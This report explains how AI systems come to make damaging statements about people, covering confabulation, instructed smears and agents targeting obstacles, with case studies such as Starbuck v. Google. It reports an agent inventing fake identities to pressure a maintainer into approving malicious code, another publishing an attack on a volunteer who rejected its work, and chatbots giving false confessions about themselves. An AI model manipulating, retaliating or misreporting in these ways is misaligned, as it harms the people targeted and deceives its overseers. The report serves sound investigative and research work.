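# Who is harmed by damaging AI statements about people: random, operator-chosen and goal-obstructing targets

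## Three sources of damaging statements and how each picks its victims

AI systems produce damaging statements about people in three main ways. A chatbot asked about a local businessman says he served time for a fraud he had nothing to do with. A candidate for a town council tells a chatbot to write a string of posts smearing her opponent. An AI agent that submitted code to a software project publishes an article attacking the volunteer who rejected it.

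A damaging statement is one that would lower the standing of an identifiable person or firm. The category is wider than defamation. Someone suing for defamation in the United States must typically prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, as Nolo's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and Libel* explains. A damaging statement can also be misleading, or true but dug up to hurt someone, such as the fact that an opponent went bankrupt twenty years ago.

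The three examples differ in how the victim was selected. Nobody chose the businessman, while the candidate chose her opponent, and the volunteer drew the attack by making a decision that the agent's task depended on. A damaging statement's selection rule is whatever determines which person it is about, so a person's risk depends on which rules could select them.

### How a model writes, looks things up and acts

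A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A second stage of training rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, which makes the model better at answering questions and following instructions. To write an answer, the model uses all the text so far, including the user's question, to assign a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds of this.

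The model does not look up facts at any point in that loop. A sentence with the wrong birthday reads as well as one with the right birthday, and if the training text contains little about a person, the model has little basis for producing the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They argue that the usual tests of AI models encourage guessing, because a correct answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a guess can only help the score. The same process also produces invented criminal convictions, which are far more harmful than a wrong birthday.

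Many products add retrieval. When a user asks a question, the software searches for relevant web pages or documents and places the passages it finds alongside the question, and the model answers from both. Retrieval supplies facts that the training text lacked and gives the reader sources to check.

Even when a search gives a model the right page, its answer can depart from what the page says. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the common failure as plausible language with too little grounding in the input, the retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge. James Keene, who is suing Google, alleges that its AI search summaries said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia" when the Wikipedia article did not say this. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that his claims remain unproven. A search can also return an accurate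 page about someone else with the same name.

A plain chatbot's words go to the screen of the person who asked. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as posting, emailing or submitting code. It uses the same kind of model as a chatbot but has different software around it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaffolding. This includes tools such as a web browser and a memory, plus the code that connects them to the model. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the scaffolding carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent with the password to a blog can research a person, write about them and publish the result before any human reads it.

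An AI system's operator is the person who sets it up or instructs it, whether an engineer running a dozen agents or an ordinary user typing into a chatbot.

### The three sources

**Confabulation**, more commonly called hallucination, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact though nobody asked for a falsehood. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation", and its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. The paper *confabulating instead of hallucinating in chatgpt and generative ai errors* (2023) also supports the term, arguing that confabulation means forming false memories with no intent to deceive. The lack of intent matters most to the victim because there is no enemy to identify.

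Who is harmed by confabulation depends on what people ask about and which names are similar. A false claim about someone appears only when a question brings that person up, by name or as an example of something. In namesake merging, facts about two people with the same or similar names are joined into one false account. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) describes several lawsuits, including one by a technologist called Jeffery Battle, who sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine attributed to him the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.

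An **instructed attack** is a damaging statement that an AI system makes because a person, the operator, told it to. The operator chooses the target, perhaps because of a grudge, a commercial rivalry or an election. Using a model lets the operator produce more statements and more fluent ones. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get what they want by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Refusals therefore reduce the number of attacks but don't change whom operators want to target.

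In **instrumental targeting**, an AI agent acts against a person, without being told to, because that person is an obstacle to its goal. The goal is usually a task an operator set, and often a harmless one. The targets are people with power over that task, such as a reviewer who can reject the agent's work, an administrator who can cut off its access or a moderator who can delete its posts. Such a person can be targeted without being famous, having an unlucky name or having offended anybody.

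Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an example of this in July 2026. An agent attempting a hacking exercise tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it then invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the software, into approving the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent used fake supporters rather than a damaging statement, but it chose its target in the same way, because it needed the maintainer's approval. AISI had left internet access on and switched some safety filters off, so the episode is good evidence that such behaviour can happen, but not of how often it does.

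*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI harms partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in a mistake it causes harm without knowing. These three categories correspond fairly well to instructed attack, instrumental targeting and confabulation, respectively.

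The fit is not exact. Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, so a program that its developer built and sold for smearing people would not qualify, even though its attacks would be instructed. Misalignment depends on what the system knows, which can be very hard to establish even under their broad definition of knowing. AISI, for example, could not say how far its agent was acting as though it were in a fictional test. Using the selection rule avoids this difficulty, because an investigator can see that the target controlled approval of the agent's code without settling what, if anything, the agent understood.

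The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, and counts both invented facts and AI systems escaping human control as malfunctions. This grouping is less useful for working out who gets hurt than it is for engineering, because it combines confabulation and instrumental targeting, which reach their victims in quite different ways.

### Why confabulation is only roughly random

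The victims of confabulation are random only in the sense that nobody singled them out. Some people are more likely to be harmed than others, just as people who cycle to work along a busy road are more likely to be in a road accident than people who stay at home.

A person's exposure is how often they are in the position that a selection rule picks out. The most obvious such position is being asked about. Employers look up applicants and customers look up builders, while a person whose name never comes up in a chatbot has almost no exposure. The form of the question matters too. NIST warns that confabulation is a particular concern when an open-ended prompt calls for a long answer, so "tell me about her career" is probably riskier for her than "where does she work?"

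The amount of writing about a person has the opposite effect. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that after its first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. Thinly documented people therefore face a higher risk per question, but well-documented people attract more questions. People in between may fare worst, because strangers look them up but the model has seen too little about them to answer reliably. This is a conjecture based on how the models work, and it would need to be checked against actual cases.

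People connected to a crime also seem more likely to be the subject of damaging statements, even if they did nothing wrong. BizCommunity's *Courts Confront Growing Wave Of AI-Driven Misinformation Claims* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT falsely claimed that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had gone to prison for bribery, mistaking his role in a case where he was the whistleblower. Judges and crime reporters plausibly face the same risk.

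### Four counts that people confuse

Estimates of how much of this is going on can differ enormously depending on what the estimator counts. There are four candidates:

- statements generated, meaning every damaging statement that a system produces, whoever sees it;
- statements published, meaning those that end up where people other than the one who prompted them can read them;
- people named, meaning the distinct persons or firms the statements are about;
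- readers reached, meaning the people who actually see a statement.

Suppose a chatbot gives the same false account of a dentist to 200 patients who ask about her on different days. It has made 200 statements about one person to 200 readers, and none has been published. Then one patient copies the answer to a neighbourhood forum, where 5,000 other people see it. There is now one published statement and 5,200 readers, but still only one person named. By contrast, a single reply to a request for examples of officials convicted of fraud could name five innocent people and reach only the person who asked.

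Real disputes vary in the same way. Keene's complaint lists false statements about one man, dated from May 2025 into September 2026, but counting them would not show how many searchers read each one. In the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host, ChatGPT told one journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist doubted it from the start and established within 90 minutes that it was false. Lambert asks how a court would treat a case in which many people received such an output, repeated it, or believed it. None of the four counts measures whether people believed a statement, so even the number of readers is an imperfect measure of harm.

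Publication also has a legal meaning, and how it applies to chatbots is disputed. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false claims from its chatbot, the company argued that the chatbot had not legally published them and that no identifiable audience had relied on them, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. Google lost its bid to escape the case in July 2026, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. A forecaster can thus count a statement as unpublished because only the person who asked saw it, while lawyers are still arguing over whether the company published it.

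The sources probably differ in how many people they harm, how many statements they produce and how many readers each statement reaches. Confabulation can affect many people, with few readers for each false claim unless someone passes it on. An operator with a grudge can generate and publish thousands of statements about one person. An agent trying to get past a reviewer may need only one post if the reviewer's colleagues are likely to read it.

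### When one event has several sources

Shah and colleagues expect many real scenarios to mix their categories, and the same is true of damaging statements. An AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot invented them because his site blocks AI tools from reading it. The attack looks like instrumental targeting and the quotations are confabulation, so they need separate explanations even though both involved the same man in the same week.

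Instructed attacks can also be hard to separate from instrumental targeting. The Decoder reports that the agent's operator says he neither commissioned the post nor read it before it went up. Shambaugh had earlier raised the possibility that somebody gave the agent a standing order to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Under such an order, the operator would call for hostility in advance without choosing the victim, who would be whoever later got in the way of the agent's task.

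Instructed attacks can also contain confabulations that harm people nobody chose to target. For example, if an operator orders a smear of a business rival, a model short of material might invent an affair between the rival and a named colleague.

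## How to establish which source produced a statement

One event can involve several sources, so an investigator should trace each damaging statement separately. The steps below work best in order, because repeated questioning can alter a chatbot's memory and companies replace models with little notice.

### Save the record first

The most useful record is the whole conversation, because the wording that led to a false claim may be several messages earlier. The investigator should also note the date and time, the exact product and model version, the account used, and whether web search and memory were on, and save any web pages the answer cites. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so anyone can check what the article at issue in James Keene's suit against Google contained at the time.

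A screenshot of the answer alone can be badly misleading because it omits the prompt. The user might have typed "write a fake biography in which she is a fraudster", which would make the statement an instructed attack.

An agent leaves a larger record, including the operator's instructions, any memory files, and a log of the commands it ran. Most of this may be on the operator's computer, where it is easy to delete. A written request to preserve it should therefore be sent early to the operator and to any company that hosts the agent or its model.

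### Ask again in neutral words

The investigator should next ask a neutral question, such as "Who is Jane Smith?", in several fresh sessions with memory and custom instructions off, ideally on an account that has never been used to ask about the person. The investigator should also repeat the original prompt word for word and compare the two sets of answers to see how much the original wording contributed.

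An accusation made in reply to a neutral question suggests confabulation, because the user did not ask about wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny reports Keene's allegation that when someone asked about his net worth, Google answered that the name "refers to a criminal".

If the accusation appears only after a leading question, the wording probably helped to produce it, and the answer is a poor guide to what a stranger would see. "How many victims does she have?" presupposes that there are victims, and a model may supply a number. Follow-up questions can make this worse, because each invented answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. In the Mark Walters case, ChatGPT elaborated on its invented accusation when the journalist prompted it further, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

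A set of answers that doesn't contain the claim is harder to interpret. Answers vary from run to run, so a few attempts can easily miss a rare claim. The company may have changed the model or added a filter. A chatbot with web search might now find news coverage of the dispute and correct itself, or repeat the accusation from that coverage.

Personalisation can mislead in the other direction. A chatbot that draws on past conversations may keep repeating an accusation because its user has spent weeks asking about it, while nobody else sees the claim.

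### Change the name

The investigator then repeats the question, changing only the name, first to a similar one and then to an unrelated one. Suppose a chatbot says that the accountant Jane Smith went to prison for arson. If asking about "Jayne Smith" brings up a real arsonist, the chatbot has probably merged the two people.

The unrelated name should be invented, so that the test doesn't create accusations against another real person. Most plausible names belong to somebody, so it's worth searching for the name first. If the chatbot gives the invented person a criminal record too, the question produces accusations regardless of whom it is about. If the chatbot makes the claim only about the original name, the cause is more likely to be specific to that person, such as something in the training text, a retrieved page or an instruction.

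Name swaps give misleading results when they change several things at once. Replacing a little-known conservative with a famous liberal changes both the person's politics and the amount of text about them in the model's training data. A fairer test would use about a dozen names on each side, matched for prominence.

### Look for an instruction

Instructions can appear in the user's messages, the system prompt, an agent's configuration files or a web page that the system read. A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An order to discredit a named person is strong evidence of an instructed attack. If the order is to discredit anyone who gets in the way, the case is a mixture of instructed attack and instrumental targeting.

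Finding no instruction is only as informative as the record is complete. Doubt remains about the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh for this reason.

A company could also train a bias into a model without leaving a trace in the prompt. Evidence would then have to come from training data, internal messages or a consistent pattern across many matched names.

### For an agent, remove the obstacle

If an agent made the statement, the investigator should establish whether the person had blocked the agent and whether that refusal came before the attack, because an agent can't retaliate against a decision it has no record of.

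The stronger test is to rerun the agent with the obstacle removed. The investigator sets up a sealed copy of the situation, with the same model, configuration and task but no way to post to the real internet. In some runs a reviewer rejects the agent's work, and in others the reviewer accepts it. In a third set, a different invented person has the power to reject the work. If the attacks appear only after a rejection and target whoever made it, instrumental targeting is the best explanation. If the agent attacks the same person even when its work is accepted, someone probably told it to.

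This test cannot distinguish an agent that attacked uninstructed from one with a standing order to punish anyone who rejects its work, because both would behave the same way. Investigators therefore have to search for instructions first, and if the configuration is missing, a rerun cannot show whether the attack was instructed. Reruns can also fail because the model has changed, the agent's accumulated memory is gone, or the agent treats the sealed copy as a test and behaves differently.

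### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit shows how much can stay uncertain when the record is incomplete. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), says he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, was falsely linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Bard cited sources that did not exist and wrote arguments for executing Starbuck. On December 13 he complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee who had tested Bard contacted him that day and offered him a way to reach its engineers.

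Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, in February 2024. Starbuck complained publicly again on February 22. Two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. The complaint contains little about the next 17 months, until his lawyers wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

Robert Starbuck sued Google on October 22, 2025, seeking more than $15 million over 22 statements dated between August 14 and October 17. They include false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Judge Meghan Adams notes in her opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), that Google has not argued that any of the statements is true. The statements from Bard are background and not among the 22.

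Fifteen of the 22 statements date from the eight days from August 14 to 21, beginning two days after the second legal letter. This looks more like somebody testing a chatbot than a sample of what ordinary users were seeing. The list therefore can't show how common the statements were, though they are still false.

There are three rival accounts of where the statements came from:

- The models made them up in response to ordinary questions.
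- Starbuck induced them by his own prompting. This is Google's position, and Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, reports the company's argument that he purposely misused its tools. His lawyer called the argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".
- Google built a bias against him into its AI. This is Starbuck's theory, which he bases largely on what Gemini told a user about itself.

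The first account is confabulation. The second could be confabulation or an instructed attack, depending on the prompts. A false answer to a leading question is still confabulation if the question did not ask for a falsehood, but a deliberate request for false accusations would be an instruction, and the operator would, unusually, have chosen himself as the target. The third would be an instructed attack with Google as the operator.

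Instrumental targeting does not fit this case, because the chatbots were answering questions and there is no sign that Starbuck was blocking any task they were carrying out.

### Testing the three accounts

The complaint quotes many answers but few of the questions, and it gives no model version numbers. In its motion, Google also notes the missing prompts and blames "misuse of developer tools", according to Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025).

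The exact product affects how easily an expert can repeat the August conversations. The complaint attributes most of the August statements to Gemma, a family of models that Google releases for developers to download and run. People can keep old copies, so an expert who knew the version, settings and prompts could repeat the conversations on the same model today. That is much harder with Gemini, which Google runs itself and updates.

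Some of the questions in the complaint were leading. The claim that at least eight women had come forward answered a question about how many victims Starbuck had. Another question was whether he was in the Epstein files, and several answers followed requests to elaborate on an article that did not exist. These exchanges partly support Google's account.

Other allegations count against the idea that Starbuck's prompting produced the statements. Starbuck says some of the false answers on August 15 came from a third party's queries. He also describes a woman whose mothers' group had pulled up a Google AI "biography" of him that mentioned assault allegations, and a stranger who had read something on Google AI and so believed Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot. If these people asked ordinary questions, his prompting cannot explain what they saw. But he has not named them or given their prompts,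 and neither side has published a set of neutral questions asked in fresh sessions.

The details of the accusations changed, as they typically do in confabulation. On August 21 Gemma described a woman who said he had abused her when she was a teenager in a youth group. Five days later Gemini described a different woman and a rape after a concert in Nashville in 2010. An October 1 account placed the supposed assault after a political event in 2011. Somebody planning a smear would have good reason to keep the story consistent, so the changes are evidence against a script. They are weaker evidence against bias, because a general slant in training could still leave the details to chance.

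Starbuck reported one name swap. Bard refused to argue that "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, should be put to death, though it had produced such arguments about him. He takes this as evidence of political hostility. But the swap changed the person's fame and possibly the preceding conversation, as well as their politics. Ocasio-Cortez is far more famous than Starbuck, and Bard based its arguments about him on the false biography it had already generated.

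He also alleges that other companies' chatbots refused to repeat the claims. That would show a fault specific to Google's models, but the cause could be either confabulation or a built-in bias. Claims Journal reports that a Meta chatbot had also falsely placed him at the Capitol riot, which a bias built by Google could not explain.

On the public evidence, confabulation is the most likely source, and leading questions made some of the answers worse. Reading the prompts could change how much of the blame belongs to the questioner. There is very little evidence of deliberate engineering apart from the chatbot's own account.

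### Why a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence

According to Starbuck, Gemini answered a prompt on September 9, 2025, by describing "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagreed with politically. It also put the number of people who had received false information about him at "approximately 2,843,917 unique users". It later added that Google's main motive was to silence a critic.

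Gemini produced these sentences in the same way as the accusations, by predicting what text should come next. Training does not in itself teach a model its developers' motives, so Gemini could report them only if somebody had written them down in its training text or in material available to it during the conversation. After a long exchange about false accusations and political bias, a dramatic confession is a plausible continuation whether or not it is true.

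The same goes for the number of users. An accurate count would require access to Google's usage logs and a review of the answers about Starbuck to decide which were false. Nothing in the complaint shows that Gemini had access to those logs. The number is also suspiciously exact for an approximation.

The figure of 2.8 million people also looks doubtful when compared with Gemini's user base. The complaint cites Google's 2025 statement that the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users, and 2.8 million is about one in 140 of 400 million. That is a surprisingly large share to have received false information about a single activist, though it isn't impossible over two years. The complaint also presents the figure as the total on October 22, the day it was filed, but its own chronology seems to show that Gemini produced the figure six weeks earlier.

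The chatbots' other statements about themselves are hard to trust. In 2023 Bard wrote that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to Starbuck. Starbuck calls this untrue in his complaint. In 2025 Gemini wrote that it had tried to flag the problem to Google and that the company had not acted, which Starbuck treats as an admission. He offers no test for telling a reliable self-report from an unreliable one.

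An investigator can ask the chatbot, in a fresh session, how many users have received false information about an invented person. If it gives a precise number, its numbers on this subject are worthless. The investigator can also ask why the company is biased in favour of that person, and then why it is biased against them, to see whether the chatbot explains whichever bias the question assumes. Failing these checks is a good reason to discard a chatbot's self-report, though the report could still be false if the chatbot passes.

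Self-reports can still provide leads. A chatbot may reproduce part of a hidden system prompt, because that text is in the model's input when it writes its answer. An investigator can then compare the output with the real file and use the file as evidence.

The law professor Eugene Volokh reached a similar view when Starbuck sued. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, he calls the supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubts they are evidence of the facts. He thinks the other allegations could support liability if Starbuck can prove them, especially the claim that Google kept publishing the falsehoods after people there knew about them.

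### What the Delaware court decided

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. In deciding such a motion, a court considers whether the lawsuit could succeed if its factual allegations were true. Delaware requires only that success be possible, and *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) describes the state's pleading rules as unusually permissive. The judge expressly declined to endorse the truth of anything in the complaint.

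Besides disputing publication, Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, routinely produced falsehoods about him. Adams replied that she could not reject the chatbot's figure of 2,843,917 users at this stage, because that would mean drawing an inference in Google's favour. She considered it at least possible that the AI tracked its users, had counted them correctly, and had given the number without improper manipulation. She then inferred from the figure that some of those users had received the 22 statements.

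Adams took the same approach to the supposed confession. Starbuck is a public figure, at least for the motion, so he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Adams would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and had reported it accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but postponed examining it until there was evidence.

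Besides the confession, she found support for malice in the letters Starbuck's lawyers had sent Google before any of the 22 statements appeared, and in the allegation that the AI had fabricated its sources. She had not seen the letters, so she allowed that they might have identified the same false claims and reached people who could have acted.

The ruling therefore gives no reason to think that the number or the confession is accurate. It does not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for the purposes of this motion that it can. It also leaves for later who read the statements, what warnings those readers saw, what the letters contained and who at Google knew.

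The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Starbuck's record of his prompts would help test Google's account. Google's usage logs could show how often other people received similar answers, at least for products it runs itself. Its training records and internal messages could help test the theory of engineered bias. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two people who approached him would probably have to testify, and that identifying them might be a problem.

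No later ruling, appeal or settlement had made the news by early December 2026. Commentary has continued, and Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses the theory that a chatbot's statements could prove its maker's malice.

### Tests and sources compared

The results below are typical ones, and a case with several sources can produce a mixture.

| Test | Confabulation | Instructed attack | Instrumental targeting |
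|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full record | Nobody asked for a falsehood | Someone asked for a damaging statement about this target | The agent turned on the person while doing another task |
| Ask neutrally in fresh sessions | The claim may return, often with different details | The claim usually disappears along with the instruction | The claim usually disappears, unless a search finds the agent's post |
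| Change the name | A similar name may reveal a mix-up; an invented name may draw similar claims | The attack follows the name in the instruction | The attack follows whoever can block the task |
| Look for an instruction | None to make a false or damaging statement | An order names or describes the target | An ordinary task, with no order to attack |
| Remove the obstacle (agents only) | Little change | The attack continues, unless the order depended on being blocked | The attack stops |

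## How a language model comes to accuse the wrong person

To accuse someone falsely, a language model has to answer a question it should have declined and fill the answer with something damaging. Researchers can explain the first step fairly well but have studied the second much less. Much of what follows about accusations is therefore inferred from experiments on harmless facts such as birthdays and sports.

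### Facts that appear once or never

Kalai and colleagues link errors to rare facts using a method Alan Turing devised for estimating what is missing from a sample. Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate is then 20%.

Turing realised that the share of items seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A guess at a birthday will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so the model's error rate will be about 20%. The number of people seen once, 200 in this case, indicates how many others are missing from the text, but the errors need not fall on those 200, because the model may have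 memorised their birthdays.

The formal result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong birthdays, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 percentage points and the formula is useless. The 1,000 statements above therefore illustrate the idea but are far too few for the theorem to give a useful minimum.

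Kalai and colleagues also show that, with enough data, a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to about the singleton rate, which is close to the minimum.

The result applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the formula allows because such a model is badly calibrated. The second stage of training can make a chatbot more like that model. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration before this stage and worse calibration after it. A finished chatbot could therefore make fewer errors than the formula suggests.

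Scoring that rewards guessing is widespread. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, for example, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. If a model is 10% sure of an accusation, making it gains an average of 0.1 points under the usual scoring but loses an average of eight points under the proposed scoring.

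An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), made a similar argument without allowing for questions or for "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates the earlier paper's claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from its claim that the model does so at about the rate at which unseen facts come up. The second claim is approximate, with an error term that grows with the ratio of training text to unseen statements.

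The theory does not cover falsehoods in the training text, which a model may repeat. It also treats all wrong answers alike, so it can predict that a model will get facts about a little-known accountant wrong, but not that the model will call her a thief.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Chatbots often decline to answer questions about complete unknowns, so rarity alone does not determine who fares worst. Two groups of researchers have looked inside models to find out how they decline.

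In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for differences between the two groups using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. One pattern was active almost exclusively on known names and another almost exclusively on unknown ones. The unknown-name pattern responds to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of Michael Jordan's name.

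These patterns affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name pattern in the smallest Gemma 2 chatbot, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that pattern, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name pattern reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

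Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that "can't answer" patterns are active by default when a user asks the chatbot a question. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" patterns that suppress them, and the chatbot answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin does not, so the chatbot apologises and says it has no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" patterns, the model assigned Batkin a sport more or less at random.

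When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-name patterns were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these patterns enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any such intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model has no other information about the person.

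The name of a local politician or the owner of a mid-sized company could easily appear often enough to seem familiar, but with few facts attached to it. This is a second reason, besides the number of questions they attract, to suspect that moderately documented people fare worst.

The evidence is only suggestive. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They often had to push the patterns far beyond their natural strength to change an answer, and strengthening the unknown-name patterns was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Both studies used models from 2024, and neither involved an accusation.

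### Five routes from a name to a false accusation

Training text almost never says that an accountant has no criminal record, so a model has few direct statements to rule out a conviction. But most people have no convictions, so a good model should rarely guess one unless something in the name, the person's history or the question makes crime a likely continuation. This can happen in five main ways, illustrated here with an imaginary Jane Smith.

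A language model can merge people who share a name. If its training text describes an accountant called Jane Smith and an arsonist called Jane Smith, it can write that "Jane Smith is an accountant who served six years for arson", even though the accountant has no connection to crime. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) uses 500 names, each shared by several Wikipedia entries (4.6 on average), and shows that models can write biographies that describe no real person even though each claim is true of someone with that name. A fact-checker who looks up each sentence separately could miss the error.

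A language model can confuse a witness with the culprit. For example, the training text may say that Jane Smith told a court her manager had taken bribes, but the model writes that she took them. Her name appears repeatedly beside "bribery", "trial" and "prison", while only a few words in each article make clear that she was the witness. If the model retains the association but loses those words, it can name her as the culprit. ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood, a whistleblower, was a convict fits this pattern.

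A related error puts the wrong person in a story the user asked about. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 245 false answers that language models gave to knowledge questions in Japanese. Many swapped one name for another of the same type, such as one former prime minister for another. If a user asks "Who went to prison over the council bribery scandal?", a model making the same kind of swap could name an innocent councillor whom the user never mentioned.

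**Association with a topic.** Jane Smith has written three books about cults, and the model calls her a former cult leader. In a harmless case, a model falsely credited Karpathy, who works on deep learning, with a famous deep-learning paper. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and all three gave wrong titles that were plausible for a computer scientist in his field. Such guesses do little harm to a computer scientist but could do a great deal to a crime reporter.

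A language model can overstate a real record. Suppose Jane Smith once paid a fine for filing her company's accounts late, and the model writes that a court convicted her of accounting fraud. A model may also report a charge as a conviction or a settlement as an admission of guilt. These statements can be harder to rebut than inventions, because a reader who searches for Smith will find that she was fined over her accounts.

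**A model can invent an accusation outright.** The training text may contain nothing that links any Jane Smith to a crime, yet when a user asks what she was arrested for, the model answers "shoplifting, in 2014". The question assumes an arrest and the model makes up the details, much as it made up a sport for Michael Batkin. *HalluScore* (2026), which tested models in Arabic, found that questions containing a false premise caused errors in every one of them.

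A model can also repeat something it invented earlier in a conversation. *HalluHard* (2026) tracked incorrect references in conversations about research questions and found that GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299 (about 5%) in later turns. The version that reasons before answering repeated 21 of 223 (about 9%). These were references rather than accusations, but they show a model building on its own earlier mistakes.

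A single false statement can result from several errors. A model might confuse Smith with a namesake who was only a witness and then wrongly describe that witness as the culprit.

### Error rates on questions about people

The best-known measurements come from PersonQA, a set of questions OpenAI built from publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results for three models that are now obsolete. The last column below is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers, assuming both are percentages of all questions.

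| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The newer o3 was right more often than o1 but also wrong twice as often. OpenAI says this is because o3 made more claims overall, and the last column suggests that it declined far fewer questions. OpenAI says o4-mini did poorly because it is a smaller model with less knowledge of the world. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted in April 2025 that as far as he could tell OpenAI had shared no other details of the test, so it is unclear how famous the people were or what the questions were.

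*FactNet* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on facts drawn from a large public database. The model answered wrongly 31.7% of the time and declined to answer 2.5% of the time on English questions whose answers involved people and organisations. Like PersonQA, this result shows that models recently made many mistakes about people and rarely declined to answer.

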